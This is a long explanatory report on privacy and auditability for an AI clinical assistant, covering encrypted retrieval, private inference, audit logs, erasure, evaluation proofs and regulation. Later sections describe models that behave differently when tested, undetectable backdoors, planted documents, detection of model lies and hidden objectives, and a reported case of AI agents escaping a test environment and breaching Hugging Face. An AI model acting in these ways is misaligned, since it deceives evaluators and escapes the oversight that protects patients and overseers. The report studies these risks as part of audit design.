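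In single-server PIR, the server receives the encrypted query and can keep it until a better attack appears. The two-server method needs no mathematical assumption to hide the query from either server alone, but the operators could combine old logs years later to recover it, so the non-collusion assumption has to hold until at least one of them deletes its copy. An eavesdropper who recorded both connections could also recover the query after breaking the encryption on each. With a TEE, the program can delete the query after answering, but a recording of the connection may survive.

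Valsorda therefore puts new encryption for connections first, although new signatures have become urgent too. For the hospital, that means replacing the key exchange between the clinician's computer and the hospital's servers before replacing a proof system whose results the regulator has already checked.

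## Where private data becomes readable, and what an audit record keeps

Encrypting the connection protects the clinician's question only while it travels. Unless the system can compute on data it cannot read, some computer at the other end has to decrypt the question. Suppose the clinician asks about a six-year-old with an unusual set of symptoms, and the assistant uses one of the private retrieval methods described earlier to hide the search from the hospital but does everything else in the ordinary way.

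### One question, from keyboard to log

| Step | Readable text | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding the question | The question | The clinician's computer, and any outside company that runs the embedding model |
| Searching | None of the question | Nobody, though the hospital knows that a search took place |
| Building the prompt | The question and the passages | The clinician's computer |
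| Running the model | The question and the passages | The technology company |
| Returning the answer | The answer | The technology company and the clinician |
| Writing logs | Whatever the software saves | Anyone with access to the logs, for as long as they exist |

Private retrieval hides the clinician's question only from the hospital's search server. The technology company still receives the question, along with passages that would reveal most of it on their own. If the same company also runs the search server, private retrieval gives the clinician almost no extra privacy.

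Private text can be exposed at the embedding step, which is easy to overlook. Many developers turn text into vectors by sending it to another company's service. Running a small embedding model on the clinician's own computer avoids this.

Both problems affect *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, April 2026), an encrypted system that its designers call "end-to-end". It is different from the PRAG of Zyskind and colleagues. The client encrypts its documents and uploads them to a cloud server, which builds the index and searches it with homomorphic encryption. In a test with 100,000 samples, a search took 1.29 seconds and found 72% of the right results (its recall). In a second version, the client decrypts intermediate scores and tells the server where to search next. That version took 7.91 seconds and raised recall only to 74%.

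When the results return, the client decrypts the passages and sends them in plain text to the language model. Li and colleagues used Qwen3, an open model that a well-equipped hospital could run itself, but the provider of a commercial model would see everything sent to it. They also used OpenAI's embeddings for both documents and queries. If these embeddings are computed through OpenAI's online service, OpenAI receives the text before the client encrypts it.

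### Keeping the prompt from the model provider

The simplest solution is to run the model on the clinician's computer, so that the prompt never leaves it. This requires a model with public weights and hardware that can run it. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of $550,000 to $1 million for a cluster that can run Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models. When they ran the much smaller Qwen3-32B on a laptop, a 128-token answer took close to an hour.

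A TEE keeps the readable prompt inside protected hardware at the provider. The company can keep its weights secret, but the clinician must again trust the chip and the people who guard it.

Cryptographic private inference hides the prompt from the machines that run the model. In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) divide the work between two servers. Neither server learns anything about the prompt as long as the two do not collude, even if both break the protocol. The client can also verify the result using information the model's owner publishes alongside the weights.

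With this method, a client that outsources the work of running Llama 2-70B stores only 179 MB, while the model's 70 billion two-byte parameters take up 140 GB. Gupta and colleagues report that the method runs 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, an earlier two-party system that offers no verification. The servers do no more computation than the original model requires.

In the medical example, the method doesn't apply to the technology company's model because the company keeps its weights secret. Merbaum and colleagues also point out that whoever prepares the verification information must not collude with the server that does the computation. A company that both publishes a model and runs one of the servers would therefore be a poor choice to prepare that information.

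Merbaum and colleagues use a single server and hide the input with a mask. Suppose the model's weights form a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the client wants to multiply it by the secret vector (5, 6). The client adds a random mask, (10, 20), and sends (15, 26). The server returns (67, 149). The client subtracts the product of the matrix and the mask, (50, 110), and gets the right answer, (17, 39).

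Computing the mask's product would normally take as much work as the original multiplication. Maverick builds each mask from a few pieces whose products anyone can calculate in advance, so the client only needs to add a few stored results. These stored results take up a lot of space, which Merbaum and colleagues call a key bottleneck.

The client also performs the steps between multiplications, so each multiplication needs a separate exchange with the server. If a model needed 300 exchanges per token, a connection with a 10-millisecond round trip would add three seconds to every token. Merbaum and colleagues therefore recommend this mode for data centres, where a trusted graphics chip, such as one in a TEE, can pass most of its work to untrusted chips nearby. The clinician would then have to trust a TEE again.

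Maverick can also run without masks. The server then sees the prompt and streams its intermediate results to the client, which checks them. In this mode, a laptop that could not run the model itself received 7 to 15 verified tokens a second from a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4, without a slow zero-knowledge proof. But that speed depends on letting the server see the prompt, so this mode doesn't solve the clinician's problem.

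| Approach | Who can read the prompt | Secret weights possible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the clinician's computer | Only the clinician | No | Large models need expensive hardware |
| TEE | The program inside the TEE | Yes | Trust in the chip and the building |
| Two servers, Gupta and colleagues | Only the clinician | No | The servers must not collude |
| Maverick with masks, Merbaum and colleagues | Only the client | No | Needs a very fast connection and a lot of storage |
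| Maverick without masks, Merbaum and colleagues | The clinician and the server | No | No privacy from the provider |

### Using privacy to check the model

Hiding the prompt can also reduce the computation needed for verification. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposed adding three test tokens at random positions in the hidden prompt. The client arranges the input so that these tokens cannot affect the real answer. The model returns scores for the possible next tokens at each position, and the client compares the scores at the test positions with a published list of correct ones. If the provider can't tell which tokens are tests, it can't save money by running the promised model only on those tokens.

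The scores identify a model precisely. In tests on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, ordinary variation between runs changed the scores by at most 10.9 on the distance measure. One step of further training changed them by at least 471, and rounding the weights to 8 bits changed them by at least 3,499.

A provider could still skip part of the real prompt. Under MPC, servers can see the number of tokens but not their contents. If they left out one random token from a 100-token prompt with three test tokens, they would escape detection 97% of the time. A second version also marks the real tokens with a hidden signal, which the client looks for in the output. There are 100 possible signals, so a provider that skipped a token would have at most a 1% chance of guessing the right one.

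The client reads this signal correctly about 99% of the time, and a single misreading makes it reject the answer. If that rate applied independently to each token, the client would wrongly reject an honest run on a 100-token prompt 63% of the time. Tolerating a few misreadings would help honest providers but also make cheating easier.

With SIGMA, the second version took 22 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B and 38 minutes to produce 100. It was about 15 times as fast as zkLLM, a 2024 proof system, but FlashProve and other newer systems are now much faster than zkLLM. The method now mainly suits someone who already uses private inference and wants a check that adds little overhead. The evidence is statistical, a trusted party has to prepare the list of correct scores, and the check fails if all the MPC servers collude.

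### What the answer gives away

Suppose the hospital has treated only one child with a certain disease, and the assistant replies that "one previous patient, aged six, recovered on drug B". Even if the system encrypted every step, that reply would reveal the child's record to the clinician. An answer that quotes nothing can also reveal private information. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes membership inference, in which an attacker uses a system's answers to work out whether a particular record is in the collection.

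Encryption controls who can read data while it is stored, transferred or computed on. Differential privacy limits what the output reveals about any one record, so a system with differentially private answers may still let its operator read every question.

The limit weakens with use, because each answer reveals a little more. If every answer adds 0.1 to the privacy loss ε, 100 answers add up to 10 under the simplest accounting rule. *Private-RAG* presents a method that adds to a record's privacy loss only when the search retrieves that record, so a record retrieved for 5 of the 100 answers would have a loss of only 0.5. The method handled hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10.

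An ε of 10 is a weak guarantee on its own. It allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000, compared with 2.2 for the ε of 0.8 in Apple's photo search. Actual leakage may be far lower than this worst case. Rare diseases pose a harder problem, because differential privacy limits the influence of any single record, and the clinician may need an answer that depends on just one.

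Differential privacy doesn't cover the list of retrieved passages that an auditor needs, unless the system adds noise to that list too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves differential privacy for sensitive logs to future research.

### What an auditor can reconstruct

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The paper cites a list of fields for such a record, including who authorised an action, what data the system accessed, how sensitive the data was and when this happened. It adds that the software should write each entry when the event happens, rather than reconstruct it later.

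The harder decision is whether to keep the text itself. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for developers that covers whether their logs contain full content or only metadata, and whether details such as the time and model version are enough to reconstruct each event. Some services keep neither by default. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, logs model calls only if customers switch logging on, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

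Suppose the assistant recommended 50 mg of a drug when the right dose was 5 mg, and the regulator opens the case a year later.

| Record | What the regulator can reconstruct | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The question, the passages and the answer, including an outdated record | Whether someone edited the log, unless it has separate protection |
| Hashes only | Whether a text that someone now produces matches the one logged | The text itself, if nobody kept it |
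| Proofs with commitments | That the committed model gave the committed answer to the committed prompt | Where the 50 mg came from, until someone opens the commitments |
| Hashes with encrypted text | Selected entries, once the operator supplies their keys | The other entries |

Only the first and last records let the regulator find the outdated dose without help from someone who kept the text elsewhere. Of the two, encrypted text exposes far less patient information in an ordinary year without investigations.

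*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a log of the last type for AI agents. Each entry records what the model proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran, what changed, and which sources the agent consulted. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy. The recorder encrypts the content and stores it separately from a chain of hashes, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. It groups entries into batches and publishes one short hash per batch on a blockchain, so the operator can't rewrite old entries unnoticed.

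Each batch has a key derived from a master key, and each entry has a key derived from its batch key. If the regulator is investigating three consultations out of a thousand, the hospital can hand over those three entry keys, and the regulator can't calculate the others from them. Without any keys, the regulator can still confirm that an entry is authentic and unchanged. But if a court orders the hospital to hand over a batch key, every entry in that batch becomes readable.

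The system added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30. The blockchain stores only hashes, so the hospital and the regulator still need to agree on who keeps the encrypted text and when they will release keys.

### Keeping inputs for a later proof

Under "predict, then prove", the company has to keep either the prompt or the saved values from the run, which contain the same patient information in another form. The hospital similarly has to keep old index snapshots.

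One remedy is a short period for challenges. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor who sends questions that look like those of ordinary users, then asks the company to prove its answers. The company records and commits to the model's scores for each token, which takes about 1 KB per token. The auditor can invent the patients in its questions, so the proofs need no real medical data. The company must briefly keep the data for every request because it can't tell which ones came from the auditor, but it can delete real users' data when the period ends.

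If the company cheats on 10% of requests and each check exposes a false answer only 1% of the time, about 3,000 questions give a 95% chance of catching it. Guo and colleagues measured an overhead of about 1% on the service. These checks provide evidence about the company's general behaviour, but the regulator in the 50 mg case wants evidence about one answer.

For a single answer, the clinician could keep the prompt and the random number that opens its commitment, while the company keeps only the commitment. In a dispute, the clinician would return both so that the company could rerun the model and prove the result. *Mandato* (2026) applies a similar idea to logs of AI agents' actions. It replaces sensitive values with hash commitments, so the operator can disclose the values later without storing personal data in bulk.

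CommitLLM makes such checks fast for open models. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass report that recording a run slows the service by 12% to 14%, and that checking a Llama 70B answer on an ordinary processor takes 1.3 milliseconds per token. As with other partial checks, errors can remain in the parts the client doesn't check. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also points out this limit.

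### Hashes that someone can guess

A log of hashes can reveal private data, because anyone with the log can hash a guess and check whether it matches an entry. Suppose an entry contains the hash of a six-digit patient number followed by one of 7,000 rare diseases. That allows 7 billion combinations, and a computer that tries 100 million a second would test them all in 70 seconds. Passages from public medical guidelines are even easier to identify, because anyone can hash them all.

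*Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) and the Spanish data protection authority, warns that hashing can carry a high risk of someone identifying the original data. Background knowledge increases the risk. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization* gives the paper's example of someone who knows that the hashes come from one Spanish operator's phone numbers.

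The published remedies include encrypting the text before hashing it and adding a random number, called a salt. The salt must stay secret, because an attacker who finds it stored next to the hash in the log can add it to every guess. Bindschaedler and colleagues check an entry by hashing its decrypted content directly, so a hospital with short, predictable entries should put a secret random number inside each one before the recorder hashes it. The recorder also leaves metadata unencrypted, namely tool names and times. An entry showing a rare-disease search during a known patient's appointment reveals a lot about that patient without any guessing.

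### Deleting from a record meant to last

An unalterable log makes it difficult for the hospital to erase the consultation if the child's parents ask. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions including legal obligations, public health and legal claims. The hospital may therefore have to keep some entries and delete others. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) counts 205 violations of the right in the law's first five years and attributes 41% of them to wrong decisions about which requests were valid. It also lists logs among the many places where deleted data can survive.

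European regulators have addressed the problem for blockchains. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, finalised its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the technology does not excuse anyone from complying with the law under these guidelines.

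PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* describes three ways to limit what a permanent record reveals:

- Encrypt the data and delete the key when someone requests erasure. The data stays unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption.
- Store a salted or keyed hash, and keep the original and the salt elsewhere. The guidelines still treat the hash as personal data.
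- Store a commitment that perfectly hides the original.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the hospital can recalculate any entry's key from the batch key, so it can still read an entry after deleting only that entry's key. To prevent this, it has to delete either the encrypted entry and every copy of it, or both the batch key and the master key, which would also end its access to other patients' entries.

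The third option gives the strongest protection. A perfectly hiding commitment works like a clock hand moved forward by a secret random number of hours. If it now points to 4, it could have started at any hour, and no amount of computing power can reveal which. Once the hospital deletes the original and the random number, the commitment reveals nothing about the patient. The drawback is that it is binding only while a mathematical problem stays hard. If someone solves that problem, the hospital could claim that the commitment had contained a different record, though the patient's data would stay hidden.

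An expiry date is simpler for the text behind the hashes. Sun and colleagues added timed deletion to Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. The hospital could set the expiry date just after the deadline for challenges. It could also apply the date to old index snapshots, which would otherwise keep records deleted from the current index.

The search index needs the same scrutiny. When a client deletes a document in Li and colleagues' system, the server marks it as deleted but keeps its encrypted vector, because other searches may need to pass through it. The vector stays in the index until someone rebuilds the index without it.

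Proof of deletion can also reveal what the hospital deleted. A public entry stating that the hospital erased a certain child's record confirms that the child was a patient. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) addresses a similar problem in trained models by giving auditors and users different access. An auditor who can examine the confidential weights sees strong evidence of the deletion, but the system suppresses that evidence in its answers to users.

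## What outside parties could and could not conclude

Suppose the technology company and the hospital give the regulator all the evidence they can: an evaluation proof, proofs of the search and the answer, hardware attestations and an unaltered log. Even if every item passes its check, the regulator still needs an argument with five premises to conclude that the assistant behaves acceptably.

| Premise | What can support it | What stays open |
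|---|---|---|
| The committed model scored 87% on the test | Cryptography (an evaluation proof) or hardware (an attested test run) | How many other models the company tried first |
| The test measures what matters to patients | Institutions, such as medical experts and independent testers | How the model handles questions unlike those in the test |
| The model that answers clinicians is the one tested | Cryptography (matching commitments) or hardware | Whether it behaves the same way outside the test |
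| The documents are authentic and suitable | Cryptography for authenticity, institutions for suitability | Whether a genuine document is correct |
| The log contains every relevant interaction | Hardware and independent records, each in part | Questions that never reached the logging software |

Even if all five premises are true, someone has to decide what "acceptably" means. If real questions were as hard as the test questions and the hospital's clinicians asked 5,000 a year, a model that scores 87% would give them 650 wrong answers. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of the errors clinicians would notice and how often they would be wrong without the assistant, neither of which can be determined by cryptography or hardware.

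### A valid score on a poor test

Suppose 350 of the 1,000 questions leaked into the training data and the model memorised the answers. If it answers 80% of the other 650 correctly, it gets 350 + 520 = 870 right, and the company can prove a score of 87%.

Such leaks are common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, and another in which score inflation grew with the amount of leaked data and model size.

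A company can also get a misleadingly high score by testing many models and publishing the best. Trask and colleagues mention a leading lab that tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. Suppose each of 27 variants would answer 87% of such questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score by about one percentage point, so the best of the 27 would score about 89% on average. The proof of that score would still be valid. The regulator can prevent both problems by making the company commit to a single model before anyone there sees the questions.

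Even a fresh, secret test can measure the wrong abilities. Multiple-choice questions about rare diseases don't show whether the assistant can find the right dose in a long patient record. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes the AILuminate safety benchmark, warns that the benchmark's prompts are artificial and that results can differ considerably from actual behaviour. One reason is that testers have to choose from an infinite number of possible prompts.

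Tests closer to real use need people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The evaluators combined ordinary model tests with red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and field testing. Cryptography could confirm which model was tested in such a trial, but the findings would depend on the people who ran it.

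*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the exact configuration they tested and the uncertainty of the result. A commitment identifies the weights more precisely than a written description could, but it doesn't record the test's purpose. For 870 correct answers out of 1,000, the usual 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way. That margin assumes the test questions are a random sample of what clinicians ask, which is rarely true of a benchmark.

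### A model that recognises the test

In the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, software in the cars behaved differently during tests than on the road. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) warn in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that the same deception is possible with machine learning.

If the technology company uses a good model for the test and a cheaper one for clinicians, the commitments won't match. But a single model may be what researchers call "eval-aware", meaning that it responds differently to questions that look like a test. Its weights are the same in both settings, so the commitments match and every proof is valid.

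The regulator can make this harder by disguising test questions as ordinary ones, as the auditor in IMMACULATE does. It can also open a random sample of logged consultations and have doctors grade the answers. If they found errors in 60 of 200 real answers, when the test score predicted about 26, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Either the real questions were harder or the model behaved differently than it did on the test. The graders would see 200 patients' details, far fewer than in a full inspection of the log.

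A backdoor is harder to find, because the model works normally until an input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. For some training methods, even an inspector with the complete weights could not find it. These results concern classifiers, which are simpler than language models, but nobody can test a language model on every possible input either.

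The technology company might not know about the backdoor if a contractor trained the model. Its commitment would then guarantee that clinicians always get the compromised version. Grading logged answers would help only if someone had already used the trigger. Evidence about the training is more useful. A training proof like ZKAUDIT's limits how far a trainer can depart from the agreed procedure, although it would not keep out poisoned training data.

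### A faithful answer to a planted document

Suppose someone adds a guideline with the wrong dose, 50 mg instead of 5 mg, to the hospital's collection. The search correctly returns the guideline and the committed model repeats the dose, so every proof is valid. If the hospital accepts only signed documents, the regulator can at least find out whose key signed the guideline.

Some researchers have tried to verify something narrower, namely that an answer follows from the passages retrieved. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, present a method that examines the values inside an open-weight model as it writes. The software averages these values over the eight most informative tokens of the answer, which gives a vector a. It converts the retrieved passages into a vector e of the same length and calculates the Mahalanobis distance between them:

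D = √((a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e))

The matrix Σ describes how much such differences usually vary in each direction. For example, if the vectors contain two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25, a difference of (2, 1) gives D² = 4/4 + 1/0.25 = 5, so D is about 2.2. A difference of (1, 2) has the same ordinary length but gives D² = 1/4 + 4/0.25 = 16.25, so D is about 4.0. The second difference is more suspicious because it is large in a direction where differences are usually small. A system with a threshold of 3 would flag only the second difference.

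In Yu and colleagues' test on a set of biomedical questions, LatentAudit scored a randomly chosen supported answer better than a randomly chosen unsupported one 94.2% of the time. GPT-4o, a much larger model acting as a judge, did so 94.8% of the time, but it took about 5.3 seconds per answer, compared with 0.77 milliseconds for LatentAudit.

It had more trouble with passages that gave only partial support. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the figure for such cases was 82% to 86%, depending on the model. This weakness matters in medicine, where a passage may name the right drug but omit the dose for children.

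False alarms would also be a problem. Half the answers in the main tests were unsupported, and the results imply an error rate of about 13% if errors were split evenly between supported and unsupported answers. If only 50 of 1,000 answers in real use were unsupported, the system would catch about 43 of them at the same error rate but also flag about 124 good answers, so roughly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

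Yu and colleagues add an optional zero-knowledge proof that takes about 12 milliseconds to produce. The proof establishes that the distance between two hidden vectors is below the threshold, but not that the committed model produced the first vector or that the second came from the retrieved passages. A dishonest company could therefore obtain a valid proof from values that no model computed. To rule this out, the company would have to link the distance proof to a much slower inference proof and to a proof of how it encoded the passages.

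Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show how well the distance detects unsupported answers. They also note that the method checks whether an answer matches the retrieved evidence, not whether it is true. With the planted guideline, "50 mg" would count as faithful.

### Interactions missing from the log

A hash chain with published hashes can reveal that someone edited or deleted an entry, but not that someone failed to write one. For example, the technology company could answer some questions on a second server that keeps no log. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims. Here, outside parties could show that the log is incomplete by finding one unlogged consultation, but they could not show that it is complete, however many logged ones they checked.

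Hardware can narrow the gap. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest recording every question and answer served in a hash chain tied to the commitment to the model. If an attested program has to add each entry before it releases the answer, the company can omit an entry only by bypassing that program. Clinicians' computers could then refuse any answer that arrives without evidence that it was logged.

The regulator can also compare the log with records that the company doesn't control. Suppose the company omits 20 of 1,000 consultations. If clinicians send the regulator copies of 50 consultations chosen at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one is missing from the log. With 150 copies, the chance is about 96%. This works only if the company can't predict which consultations the regulator will check.

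*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a more thorough method for large AI facilities. Network taps record the traffic to and from the servers, other machines repeat the computations to check them, and physical monitoring protects the equipment. The design is meant to work even if the two sides have no digital component that both trust. It might suit an agreement between governments, but the effort would be hard to justify for a single hospital.

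None of these methods covers a clinician who types the question into a different chatbot on a phone. If that chatbot's answer caused the harm, the hospital's log could be complete and still not help the regulator.

### How much access an audit needs

In a research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers argue that a provider's proofs can emulate white-box access, meaning direct inspection of a model's internal workings, because regulators can specify the questions they want answered. The provider proves that its training data has certain statistical properties, that it trained the model on that data, and that the certified model answered every client's query.

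Combining verifiable computation and private retrieval works for questions that a regulator can write down in advance, but an investigator looking for unexpected behaviour may not yet know what to ask. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

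Goyal and colleagues also measured how much access helps. They trained small neural networks as stand-in auditors and varied the model internals each could see, the number of queries it could make and its size. The answer depended on the task:

- Fairness. The auditor estimated how much a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than a view of the internals.
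- Manipulation. The auditor judged whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive.
- Lies. The auditor looked for lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single hidden layer was crucial, and further layers added little.

An inference proof ties each output to its input, so it would settle the manipulation question without any access. But a proof that the committed model wrote a sentence doesn't show whether the sentence is honest. To check for lies, a company could run an agreed lie detector on the model's internals and prove the result, though the detector might miss new kinds of lies. When Goyal and colleagues tested their detector on kinds of lies absent from its training data, more access did not always help.

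The fairness and manipulation tests used small classifiers that the team had trained for the purpose, so they are weaker evidence about commercial systems. They still suggest that a regulator should decide what kind of access to demand based on the harm it is looking for.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has built this idea into its proposed standards. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a scale of assurance that runs from limited to very high as auditors get more access and assess the system more comprehensively. On this scale, a regulator with only an evaluation proof could be certain of the score and still have limited assurance about the system.

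A recent investigation shows how narrow outside access can be. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Cryptographic proofs could have made the answers to those seven questions more reliable, but would not have allowed the researchers to investigate other questions.

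### What the pilots showed

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust unless it protects the secrets of both the model's owner and the evaluator, and that current methods mostly neglect the evaluator's.

The nonprofit OpenMined has run several trials with PySyft, its open-source software that lets researchers study data and models they can't see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) explains the basic procedure. A researcher proposes a question, the system's owner approves it, and the researcher learns only the answer. The approval step protects trade secrets, but it also lets the owner reject an awkward question unless a law or contract forbids this.

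In 2023, OpenMined worked with the Christchurch Call, a coalition formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. Outside researchers studied the effects of a platform's algorithms using data on which videos it had shown people, without seeing the raw data. According to OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs*, this removed the need for extensive legal review. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* examined a non-public training dataset held by the research group EleutherAI, mainly to demonstrate the method rather than to learn about the dataset.

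Accounts of a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute differ. OpenMined's earlier summary says it tested safety evaluations for frontier models while keeping the institute's biology data and Anthropic's weights private. Trask and colleagues, who include OpenMined staff, report that the trial used GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that both were public. A Lawfare article used this trial to argue that the approach "could be applied at scale today", but a test on five rows of public data is weak support for that claim.

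Two years later, in August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, without seeing its secret weights or showing Google their confidential questions. AVERI used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content.

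The AVERI test ran inside a TEE on a Google Cloud server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, each side checks an attestation before uploading anything, and the software runs only code that both sides have approved. Google loaded the weights, AVERI supplied the encrypted prompts, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses.

The code itself can contain secrets, which makes it hard to approve. The planned solution lets each side hide parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. An evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code won't leak the questions.

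The pilot only partly implemented that solution. The Gemini software relied on proprietary functions that the team decided would take too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These compromises matter because the evaluators were trying to hide their questions from Google. Trask and colleagues base the security of a TEE on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude against the user. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. It also had physical access to the server, verified the attestation and supplied code that nobody else had fully examined. The pilot shows that organisations with real secrets can agree on such a test and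 complete it, but the secrecy of the questions still depended partly on Google's honesty.

The technical report gives no scores, so readers can't conclude anything about the model's safety from it. The published procedure also doesn't check whether the weights in the TEE are the ones used in Google's public service. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and say the main obstacles were legal agreements, code review and coordination between people. Faster proofs would not remove those obstacles for the hospital either.

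### What regulators could do with proofs

South and colleagues note that authorities would find it very hard to enforce the transparency duties that the EU and the US had introduced for AI companies, and they offer evaluation proofs as a technical safeguard. Proving results after the fact would suit medical models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, because their performance must remain auditable over time.

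Balan and colleagues propose that regulators check proofs on users' behalf. A company that wants to keep its model's architecture secret could show the proofs only to the regulator, which would then issue a certificate. This would also help people who have had their data removed from a model, who would otherwise have to check every update to make sure the data had not been put back. Clinicians would no longer need to understand proofs, but they would have to trust the regulator's competence and could not repeat its checks.

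Scaramuzza and colleagues give proofs a more modest role. Their system, ZKMLOps, manages the production of proofs for an audit, and they illustrate it with a bank that must show which model calculated its credit scores. The bank proves that the approved model processed approved data. Before issuing a certificate, the auditor must still check three things:

- where the approved data came from;
- whether the proved statement matches what the regulation requires;
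- whether the bank actually uses the committed model.

They call the last of these the "deployment integrity gap" and recommend closing it with hardware attestation or signed logs. The second check is easier to overlook. A bank could prove that its model calculated a score correctly without showing what the law requires, which is that the score doesn't discriminate.

ZKMLOps also requires engineers to record why they chose a proof system and what its weaknesses are. In the bank example, they accept ezkl, which a large quantum computer could break, because the proof needs to stay relevant for only 5 to 10 years. Ezkl uses the pairing-based cryptography that came under suspicion in December 2026. A written record would help an auditor find the affected proofs, but the original reasoning would need to be re-examined.

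In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about technical tools in general. They list verifiable audits among the unsolved problems, describe many of the tools they discuss as hypothetical, and make no claims about whether solutions are feasible. They also warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems, because such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems. South, who supports evaluation proofs, co-wrote the paper, so the two positions are evidently compatible.

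### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act classifies many AI systems as high-risk and requires evidence that they meet standards of transparency, robustness and human oversight. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by a year or more, so a hospital has to check which dates now apply. Inference proofs and attested logs could provide some of the required evidence, such as records of which model gave an answer. They can't show whether human oversight is adequate, because that depends on how clinicians work with the assistant.

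California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. Goyal and colleagues say the law requires these developers to report only "critical safety incidents", defined narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. The breach of Hugging Face did not trigger this duty. A proof could help establish what a model did during an incident, but it would not make a company report an incident outside that definition.

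Neither law names zero-knowledge proofs as a way to comply. The UK government has published *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* as an example of an assurance technique, but that doesn't make the audit results legal evidence. Scaramuzza and colleagues leave trials with real companies to future work, and neither they nor Balan and colleagues report that any regulator has accepted a proof as evidence of compliance.

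The lack of standards is one obstacle. Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs and no common format for distributing them outside systems such as certain blockchains. A regulator that received proofs from ten companies might need ten different programs to check them and experts to judge whether each was sound. It would also have to specify the exact statement each company should prove, since two valid proofs of "accuracy" could refer to different tests, rounding and model versions.
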